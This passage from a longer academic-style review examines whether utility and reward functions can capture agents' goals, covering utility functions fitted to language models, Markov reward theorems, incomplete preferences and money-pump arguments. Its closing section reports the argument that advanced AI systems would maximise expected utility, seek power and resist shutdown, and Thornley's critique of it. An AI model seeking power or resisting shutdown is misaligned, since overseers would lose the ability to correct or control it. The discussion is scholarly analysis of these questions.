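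The proof depends on choosing a programming language in which these operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic pairs are complex. Their central point is still hard to reject. People agree surprisingly often about what others want, and the researchers conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which ends are likely and what counts as a mistake. With such assumptions, behaviour can reveal a good deal about an agent's ends. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes a particular form of utility over money-like tokens, environmental benefits and inequality. A model's choices then show how many tokens an environmental unit is worth to it, but not the common factor multiplying all three weights, so the paper fixes that factor by requiring the weights to add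 up to one.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of measurement because they will answer thousands of questions about gambles and outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and usually asked it ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the most informative comparisons.

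The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability between 0 and 1. When the averages are equal the probability is one half.

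Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as the expected utility theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also revealed preferences that a model's answers to direct questions may contradict. For example, in GPT-4o's utilities, about ten lives in the United States had the same value as one life in Japan.

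These results support a falsifiable version of the representation claim. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, so a utility function would have fitted random or circular preferences badly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes one such restriction explicit by requiring that a model give an option the same utility whatever its label. Without this requirement, a theorist could explain away any inconsistency by counting "the car, listed first" and "the car, listed second" as different outcomes.

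Labels and order affected some answers. GPT-4o consistently chose a car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car, but when the sum was $3,000, it chose whichever option was labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better. The interpretation is plausible for the car, but it is still an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The forced choice also gave models no way to decline to rank two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent.

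Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear models to predict the utilities from the language models' internal activity. In larger language models, these predictions were nearly as good as the utilities fitted directly to choices. This gives some support to realism about utility, since it suggests that the numbers correspond to something inside the model. It does not show that the model uses that information when it chooses.

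### How stable the fitted preferences are

The original study tested stability by translating the questions into seven languages, changing their punctuation and wording, and placing them after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Other studies have found less stability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that leading models' cultural preferences were erratic and depended heavily on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) shows that a model ranks countries differently depending on the setting in which a company deploys it. Software logs are a weaker test than deployment settings because they contain nothing relevant to the questions.

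*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models were given every pair from sets of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. They chose which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. If the choices come from one ranking with the same noise on every item, a model that usually picks i over j and j over k should pick i over k at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, and controlling for wording and order did not remove the violations.

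This does not directly refute the earlier fits, because they let each outcome have its own amount of noise, which allows a single ranking to break the rule. But a single ranking of averages cannot produce a cycle in a model's usual choices, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced one. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

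Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several consistent rankings. Consistent rankings can combine to form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If a third of voters rank three candidates ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings was close to five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. However, the estimate was also almost five for OLMo 3 7B, a small model, when it compared city populations. Those comparisons have correct answers, so several rankings can be a sign of confused knowledge as well as of competing values.

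These models were fairly small, and the trend with capability favours the earlier study. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out their choices, and found that preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability rose. A single function may therefore represent the most capable models quite well within a given context. None of this supports the specification claim, because researchers derived the functions from choices the models had already made, and the functions cover only the outcomes on the list.

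### Preferred outcomes and effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested something closer to willing. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, and the functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical failure reports as competition entries. Each prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

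If the models had been committed to their preferred outcomes, they should have worked harder for them, but entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of doing better, since simply telling them to try hard produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time. They also took the sponsor into account. When the prize was for a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause, perhaps because developers had trained the models to avoid such causes.

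This evidence bears on the identity claim because a function can predict nearly all of a model's choices between outcomes while the model does nothing extra to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The hopeful resident likewise ranks a clean river first but never collects a water sample. This gap between ranking and acting may not exist for every task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence is better evidence that an agent wills an end than an answer of "A" or "B", because it requires the agent to take further steps toward that end.

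## Reward functions and the goals they can express

Most ends take many steps to bring about, and a score for the finished history gives an agent no guidance along the way. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, the agent therefore usually receives a reward at every step, and the rewards are added up. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that such a total is enough to describe any goal. His *reward hypothesis* is that anything people call "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected value of a cumulative sum of rewards, where each reward is a scalar signal that the agent receives.

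A scalar signal is a single number, so an agent that has to be both fast and safe still gets only one score at each step. This number either comes from outside the agent or follows from what the agent has just observed. The cumulative sum is the total of these rewards over time, where later rewards may count less than earlier ones. An agent maximises the expected value of this sum by following the policy with the highest average total.

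The phrases "goals and purposes" and "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis are vague. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. If an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour maximises, the hypothesis is trivially true, since it holds even for a stone.

### From preferences to rewards

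Bowling and colleagues make both phrases precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that can happen. They object to defining a goal by the behaviour that counts as pursuing it, because the goal would then already contain the policy and leave an intelligent agent very little to work out. Their definition allows someone to want a clean river without knowing how to clean it.

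On their account, an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the first policy's probability distribution over histories to the second's. A reward function captures the agent's goal if ranking policies by expected total reward gives the same order. "Well thought of" therefore means only that a reward function can represent the goal in this way.

The four utility axioms almost settle the matter by themselves. They supply a utility u(h) for every history h, and a designer can pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

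r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here a step t is one observation together with the action that follows it, and h·t is the history h followed by t. If the utility of a woman's history goes from 0 to 3, then to 2 and then to 7, her rewards are the changes, 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. But the step with a reward of −1 might have a reward of 5 after a different history, so calculating the reward requires knowing everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a reward can depend on the latest step alone, which makes it a *Markov* reward.

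Their answer is a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a woman prefers an evening at a concert, A, to an evening at the cinema, B, and either evening may begin with a wait for the bus, t. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, the discount for that step, such that for any two histories A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If the concert has a utility of 10, the film has a utility of 4, and waiting halves the utility of whatever follows it, the gap between the two must shrink from 6 to 3. If the wait itself has a utility of −1, waiting and then hearing the concert has a utility of 4, and waiting and then seeing the film has a utility of 1.

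Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, without referring to utilities. One gives the woman a two-thirds chance of the wait and the concert, and a one-third chance of the cinema with no wait. The other gives her a two-thirds chance of the wait and the cinema, and a one-third chance of the concert with no wait. Both have an expected utility of 4, since ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4 and ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.

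Their Markov reward theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are utilities, rewards and discounts such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive this equation from the axioms, let the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, have a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. Applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the equation. Using it repeatedly on a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of rewards.

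This equation makes an objective function much easier to write down. An agent with ten possible observations and five possible actions has 50 possible steps but nearly a hundred quadrillion possible histories of ten steps. The first four axioms allow a separate utility for each history. With the fifth axiom, 50 rewards and 50 discounts determine all of these utilities. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the rewards and discounts from the agent's preferences. The specification claim is therefore most plausible for ends that satisfy the fifth axiom.

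Many ordinary ends violate the axiom, which lets a step shrink or erase the difference in value between two futures but never reverse it. Suppose a man would rather stay at home on Friday than help a colleague move house, unless he has promised to help. Making the promise reverses his preference, and no discount between 0 and 1 can do that. Letting him keep a diary can solve the problem. If he sees the promise in his diary on Friday morning, staying at home after promising and staying at home without promising are different steps, and they can earn different rewards. Bowling and colleagues also extend the theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does and rewards it accordingly, so the designer could keep the diary instead.

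### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same problem with only two states and two actions. Suppose a man makes one call on Saturday and one on Sunday, each to either his brother or his sister. He wants to phone both of them every weekend, in either order. Of his four possible policies, brother–sister and sister–brother are acceptable, while brother–brother and sister–sister are not. The question is whether a designer can reward each call, based only on the day and the sibling, so that both acceptable policies are optimal and the other two are not.

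Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. Then calling either sibling on Saturday is part of an optimal policy, as is calling either on Sunday. Since Sunday's reward doesn't depend on whom he called on Saturday, he can combine any of these calls without losing any reward. Calling his brother twice or his sister twice is therefore also optimal.

Even if the two acceptable policies could differ in value, no reward could put both above the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable pair contains every possible call exactly once, and so does the unacceptable pair, so their total values are equal. Allowing different values does help with some other goals. If the only unacceptable policy were to phone his sister twice, no reward could make the other three equally good without making that one just as good. But a reward of 1 for every call to his brother would put all three above it.

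The argument seems to assume that Sunday comes whatever the man does on Saturday. If one of the Saturday calls kept Sunday from coming, his plan for Sunday would make no difference after that call. An acceptable policy and an unacceptable one would then have the same total reward, so the reward would still fail to separate them. Abel and colleagues report that the goal still cannot be expressed, whatever the discount and however the actions lead from one state to the other.

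Two other conditions matter more. One is that the designer has to care about both acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. A designer could reward calling the brother on Saturday and the sister on Sunday, and the man would phone them both. This behaviour would satisfy his end, but the reward would misrepresent that end, because the opposite order, which he thinks is just as good, would have the lowest total reward of the four policies.

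The state must also leave out Saturday's call. If the man remembers on Sunday whom he phoned on Saturday, the designer can reward him for phoning the other person, and the difficulty disappears. The example satisfies the first four axioms and violates only the fifth, because Saturday's call determines which Sunday call is better.

Abel and colleagues tested how common it is for a goal to be one that no reward function can express. In small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether any reward function expressed each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function, and these sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. Few people have ends that resemble a random set of policies, so these results do not show how often reward functions fail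 to express real goals.

### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of goal that people actually have. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward must then guide the choice among imperfect ones.

Skalse and Abate first consider agents with several objectives. Suppose a mother divides ten free afternoons between two children and judges a plan by how many afternoons the child who gets fewer receives. An even split scores 5, and giving all ten to one child scores 0. They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. With weights w₁ and w₂, giving one child everything scores 10w₁ or 10w₂, and an even split scores 5w₁ + 5w₂. That is halfway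 between the other two scores, so the even split cannot score higher than both, and no single Markov reward can reproduce the mother's ranking.

Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem also excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum. This supports Korsgaard's point that balancing one's ends need not mean adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards with a minimum for each can express more goals than a single reward can. The man with two siblings, for instance, could count his calls to each separately and require at least one call to each.

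It is less clear that every goal with a minimum is reasonable. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a courier wants to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one accident a year. Plan A brings 100 deliveries a day and no accidents, and plan B brings 200 deliveries a day and two accidents a year. She prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she carries out her plan or stays at home all year. Plan A then averages 50 deliveries a day and no accidents, and plan B averages 100 deliveries a day and one accident a year. She now prefers B because it brings more deliveries and is within the limit.

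An employer with hundreds of couriers might sensibly set a limit on the average. For a single courier the goal looks odd, because if the coin lands on work, she does exactly what she had ruled out. Bowling and colleagues suggest a further axiom that excludes such reversals. It requires that what best serves a goal after a given history not depend on histories that might have happened but did not.

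Risk aversion causes a different problem. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million. In a single choice, a utility function can capture this by rising more slowly as the sum grows, as the square root does. But on a square-root scale the first $100 is worth 10 and the next $100 only about 4.1, so the reward for earning $100 would have to depend on how much the agent had already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is constant and at least one half, any two Markov rewards that rank all histories in the same order have totals that differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. A designer therefore cannot make the agent more cautious by changing the reward without also changing how it ranks histories.

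The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. If the agent can never return to a state, the current state may show how much reward the agent has received so far, and the designer can then build some caution into the reward function. But the designer must know the environment in detail to do this, and the reward function may not work in another environment.

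Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the starting state. A hiker, for instance, may want to keep a way back open without ever using it. For any one mountain, a designer can penalise the places from which there is no return, so an ordinary reward can rank the hiker's policies correctly. But no single reward does this for every mountain, so the designer has to know the terrain before writing the reward, even though the hiker can state her goal without knowing it.

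Scoring whole histories does not fully solve this problem, for the same reason as in the experience machine case. If a bridge collapses behind a hiker who never turns round, her history is the same as if the bridge were still standing, although she no longer has a way back.

Programs can learn to pursue goals of all three kinds. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms for strict priorities, minimum levels, limits on risk and some modal goals. These algorithms do not start from a single Markov reward.

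### Other notations for goals

If Markov rewards cannot express everything, a designer might look for a better notation. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them. They count one notation as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Five notations turned out to be incomparable in power, since each can express a ranking that none of the other four can:

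- Reward machines: a finite set of memory states determines which reward function applies at each step.
- Linear temporal logic: a formula built with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" is true or false of a whole history, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula comes out true.
- Limit average reward: a policy's score is its average reward per step in the long run.
- Regularised reinforcement learning: each reward is reduced by a term that depends on how the policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions.
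- Outer nonlinear Markov rewards: the designer calculates the expected total reward and then applies any function to it.

These notations differ in the goals they can express. Suppose a night watchman's goal is never to leave the door unlocked. If he has any fixed chance of forgetting each night, he is certain to forget eventually. A temporal logic formula therefore scores him 1 if he never forgets and 0 if he has any such chance. A reward machine cannot reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in his policy makes only a tiny change in his discounted total. But a formula has only two values, so it cannot rank three policies in strict order when nothing depends on chance. A long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning, such as a disastrous first week. An outer function can express the goal of succeeding with a probability of at least one half, without preferring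 any higher probability. No function that scores individual histories can do this, because a higher probability of success would always give a higher expected score.

The most expressive notation is a complete ranking of all policies, which can express everything by definition. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so nobody could write the ranking down. Another highly expressive notation applies an arbitrary function to the expected totals of several rewards. To be fully expressive, it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 100,000 rewards in the same environment. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no program could, in general, optimise objectives written in the most expressive notations, although they did not study this.

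A notation that gives every policy its own number can also distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. People can care about such differences. A healthy man may share exactly the same history with two friends, even though only one of them would have come if he had fallen ill. Because Bowling and colleagues define goals by histories, they have to count the two friends' policies as equally good.

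### Replies and extensions

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has relied too heavily on three assumptions. Researchers concentrate on modelling environments instead of agents, treat learning as a search that stops when it finds a solution, and assume that every goal amounts to maximising reward. The paper recommends abandoning the first two and treating the third with more care. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts the five axioms, including completeness, which some philosophers reject because they think certain values are incomparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also describe preferences as just another language for goals, and expect there are more.

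They also point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Anyone who defends objective functions by assigning commitment to the rest of the agent is therefore relying on a part that researchers have not agreed how to model.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the Markov reward theorem but argue that living things violate its axioms. They think the completeness axiom fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other. This seems to confuse ranking organisms with ranking the options open to an agent. A grasshopper can have complete preferences about where to jump without ranking itself against grass, and evolution is not an agent with preferences.

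Hamidi and Deacon's case against independence is stronger. An animal has to keep its temperature and acidity within lethal limits, so its drives work more like the courier's accident limit than like quantities to maximise. Whether these drives violate independence depends on whether the limit applies to the average, as the courier's does, or to what actually happens to the animal. They also ask where rewards come from. Engineers supply a program's rewards, but an animal's depend on what its body needs to keep stable, and evolution shaped those needs. The theorem does not address this question because it takes preferences as given.

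Other researchers have proposed changing the notation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for rewards that are ordered lists of numbers, which suit strict priorities such as Ana's refusal to risk publishing plagiarised work. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) would eliminate the reward function and let goals, constraints and a model of the world guide planning. Its main argument against rewards is that maximising them makes plans hard to interpret. That is a reason to avoid rewards even for goals they can express, since a single total does not show which goal or constraint a plan has failed to meet.

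In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics. They treat rewards as syntax, like the words of a sentence, and preferences over behaviour as their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. Abel and Ho also argue that people combine goals rather than behaviours. Suppose a rat knows the best routes to a large cheese by way of a blue one and by way of a pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss the other two. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

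If Abel and Ho are right, the theorems about rewards concern translation from one language into another. The man with two siblings can state his end clearly but cannot translate it into a Markov reward, though a reward machine with three memory states can express it. His case shows a limit of one notation and leaves open whether some other function could capture his end. The theorems are less useful for a woman who cannot say whether she would rather be a dentist or a poet, because the algorithm that Bowling and colleagues use to construct a reward function begins by sorting the options from worst to best, which she has not been able to do.

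## Ends that cannot be ranked against each other

Suppose a student, Vera, has places at a dental school and on a poetry course, and can't say which career she prefers. She might be indifferent between them. She might prefer one without knowing it, because she has experienced neither. Or she might know both careers well and still neither prefer one nor consider them equal. The completeness axiom rules out this last case.

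Philosophers say that Vera has a *preferential gap* between A and B if she neither likes A at least as much as B nor likes B at least as much as A. If she were indifferent, she would like each at least as much as the other. She might toss a coin in either case, so a single choice does not show whether she is indifferent or has a gap. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes a test, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether she now prefers it. If Vera is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, she will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But if she is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg, in which case she has a gap.

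Two ends can be ranked even if they have no common unit. Goodman (2021) points out in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has a unit for the enjoyment of watching television and of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Goodman defends, also distinguishes hard choices from important ones. Marrying the person one loves can be an easy decision even though it is a big one, while choosing between holidays in Italy and Ethiopia can be hard although little depends on it.

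Here, two ends are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for things that cannot be compared at all. She thinks dentistry and poetry may instead be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her best-known argument, from a 2002 article, concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist, so they are comparable. Now imagine a series of slightly better artists leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Some critics distrust this reasoning because a similar argument seems to prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed.

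### The small-improvement argument

Thornley's test is a version of what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. Let A be dentistry, B poetry, and A+ dentistry with a slightly higher salary.

1. Neither A nor B is better for Vera.
2. A+ is better for her than A.
3. A+ is not better for her than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
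5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and A is neither better than, worse than nor equal to B.

If the two careers are exactly equal, an extra $100 a year should be enough to make Vera give up poetry.

No function that gives each career a single number can reproduce her judgments. Since she judges neither A nor B better, u(A) and u(B) must be equal. Since she judges A+ better than A, u(A+) must be higher than u(A), and so higher than u(B). But she does not judge A+ better than B. Scoring whole histories, which helped with golf and the repaid debt, does not help here, because A, B and A+ could be complete histories and would still get one number each.

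She can still choose sensibly with these judgments. Whenever A+ is available, she can turn down A and take either A+ or B, since neither is worse than any other option. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which arguments like Chang's reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

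Experiments suggest that people sometimes cannot rank their options. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) works out which choices under uncertainty someone with complete preferences could make. Many of the choices that violated expected utility theory also violated more flexible models of complete preferences. The paper attributes people's deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options.

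Forced choices hide these gaps in people, as they did in the language models that Mazeika and colleagues questioned. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the human judgments that developers use to align AI systems. People who must always state a preference can look irrational when they simply cannot compare the options.

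### A set of functions instead of one

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him in support of abandoning it. In 1962 Aumann showed that a utility function can exist without completeness. The function always gives a higher number to the option the agent prefers, but it may also give one of two options a higher number when she prefers neither.

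Suppose we score each career for income and creative work, so that A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and A+ = (3.1, 1). Adding the two scores gives 4, 4 and 4.1. The sum correctly ranks A+ above A, but it also ranks A+ above B, even though Vera has no preference between those two.

Later theorists removed the extra rankings by using a set of functions. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

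X ≽ Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U,

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X. One option therefore counts as better only if every function puts it at least as high and they do not all call it a tie. Suppose Vera's set contains every function that gives income a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives creative work the rest:

| Weight on income | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
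| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.26 |

A+ beats A at every weight, so it is better. B beats both A and A+ at a weight of 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6, so Vera has no preference between B and either of them. A raise that lifted dentistry's income score above 4 would change this, because dentistry would then beat poetry at every weight.

This preserves a version of the representation claim, since the set reproduces all of Vera's preferences and adds none. But the set is not an objective function, because it does not give each outcome one number, so the identity claim no longer has a value to refer to. The set rules out choosing A when A+ is available, but it does not settle the choice between A+ and B. A designer could settle it by averaging the weights, but at a weight of 0.5, A+ scores 2.05 and B scores 2, which attributes to Vera a preference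 she does not have.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should sometimes leave such questions open. It recommends rewards with several components, or ranges instead of exact utilities, so that a system can recognise a hard choice and bring it to somebody's attention. Its example is a person who can either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper suggests modelling her decision in three stages. She judges the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts on whatever partial ranking results.

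Sets of functions give odd results for gambles. Suppose Vera could also teach literature, which scores (1.9, 1.9) and so gets 1.9 at every weight. She prefers neither dentistry nor poetry to teaching, because dentistry gets only 1.8 at a weight of 0.4 and poetry gets only 1.8 at a weight of 0.6. But a coin toss between dentistry and poetry has an expected score of 2 at every weight, so she must prefer the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to teaching.

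This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). The principle says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that it conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences over a rich enough range of options are incomplete, and he develops a theory that gives up independence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

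Sets of utility functions drop completeness but keep transitivity. Real preferences may violate both axioms, as they do in experimental data reported in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026). Models without either axiom are coherent in principle, according to the paper, but nobody has yet put one in the standard form of theories of risk or tested it against data.

### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers accept Vera's judgments but deny that they reveal a gap. One career may be better for her even if she can't tell which. That would explain why a small raise doesn't settle the choice, since she doesn't know how large a difference it would have to outweigh. Many hard choices are like this. An investor choosing between two stocks knows what she wants but not what the returns will be, and a donor choosing between Save the Children and Greenpeace may be unsure which cause matters more.

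Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. A diner tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. She finds that neither tastes better, and that adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. The case is convincing if people cannot be wrong about what tastes good to them. But nobody can try out forty years of dentistry before choosing it, so ignorance explains Vera's difficulty much better than it explains the diner's.

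Vagueness is another possible explanation. Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law, and distinguishes incomplete preferences from preferences that are complete but indeterminate. If Vera's preferences are indeterminate, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way of making them precise. Under each weight, she prefers A+, prefers B or is indifferent, so it is true that one of the three holds, but there is no fact about which. The same set of functions fits both this view and Chang's, so we cannot use the mathematics to decide between them.

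A defender of objective functions is best off if Vera has an exact weight for income but doesn't know it, because an accurate function then exists and she might discover it. The defender's position is much weaker if the weight is vague, because a function that sets it at 0.53 then misrepresents her, however carefully somebody chose the number.

### Trading into a loss

If incomplete preferences were irrational, the defender could dismiss Vera's pattern as a mistake. The usual argument that they are irrational relies on a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. Chang suggested a simple one in 1997. Vera starts with A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and she may accept, because she does not prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers to swap B for A, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+,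 even though she knew from the start which offers were coming.

But Vera might stop after the first trade, and Gustafsson accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone. He therefore builds one that forces her to make both trades, using a principle of precaution under which it is irrational to refuse an offer if refusing could leave you with something worse than accepting would and could not leave you with anything better.

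Suppose Vera holds the dental place, and a trader makes her four offers in turn. If she accepts one, the trading stops. If she refuses them all, she keeps her place and pays nothing.

1. Pay $100 and keep dentistry.
2. Pay $200 and keep dentistry.
3. Swap dentistry for poetry.
4. Swap dentistry for poetry and pay $100.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. She has no preference between dentistry and poetry at a cost of $100, so she might accept the fourth offer. If she refuses the third, she could end up paying for poetry that she could have had for nothing, or with dentistry, which she does not prefer to poetry. Precaution therefore requires her to accept the third offer, so at the second she is choosing between poetry and dentistry at a cost of $200, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could cost her $200 instead of $100, and could not bring her anything she prefers. So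 she accepts it, and pays $100 for the place she already had.

Thornley answers that Vera can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She will not pay $200 after refusing to pay $100, or pay for poetry at the fourth offer after refusing it for nothing. She ends up with dentistry or poetry and keeps her money. Thornley also shows that the policy never makes her choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices. Bradley likewise argues in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about scuba and safari holidays, that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

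Gustafsson objects to using past options in this way. He thinks only the options still open to Vera should guide her choice, and A+ is a sunk cost once she has given it up. This objection works against a man who sits through a dull film because he paid for the ticket, since he would rather leave. But Vera has no preference between the options in front of her, so her policy doesn't make her take one she likes less.

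### The dispute over coherence theorems

AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it in some way and better in none. They inferred that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, and would therefore probably seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none establishes the first step:

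- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences.
- Dutch book arguments do show that someone can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern degrees of belief that break the rules of probability and place no limits on preferences.
- The complete class theorem shows that policies avoid being dominated only if they maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

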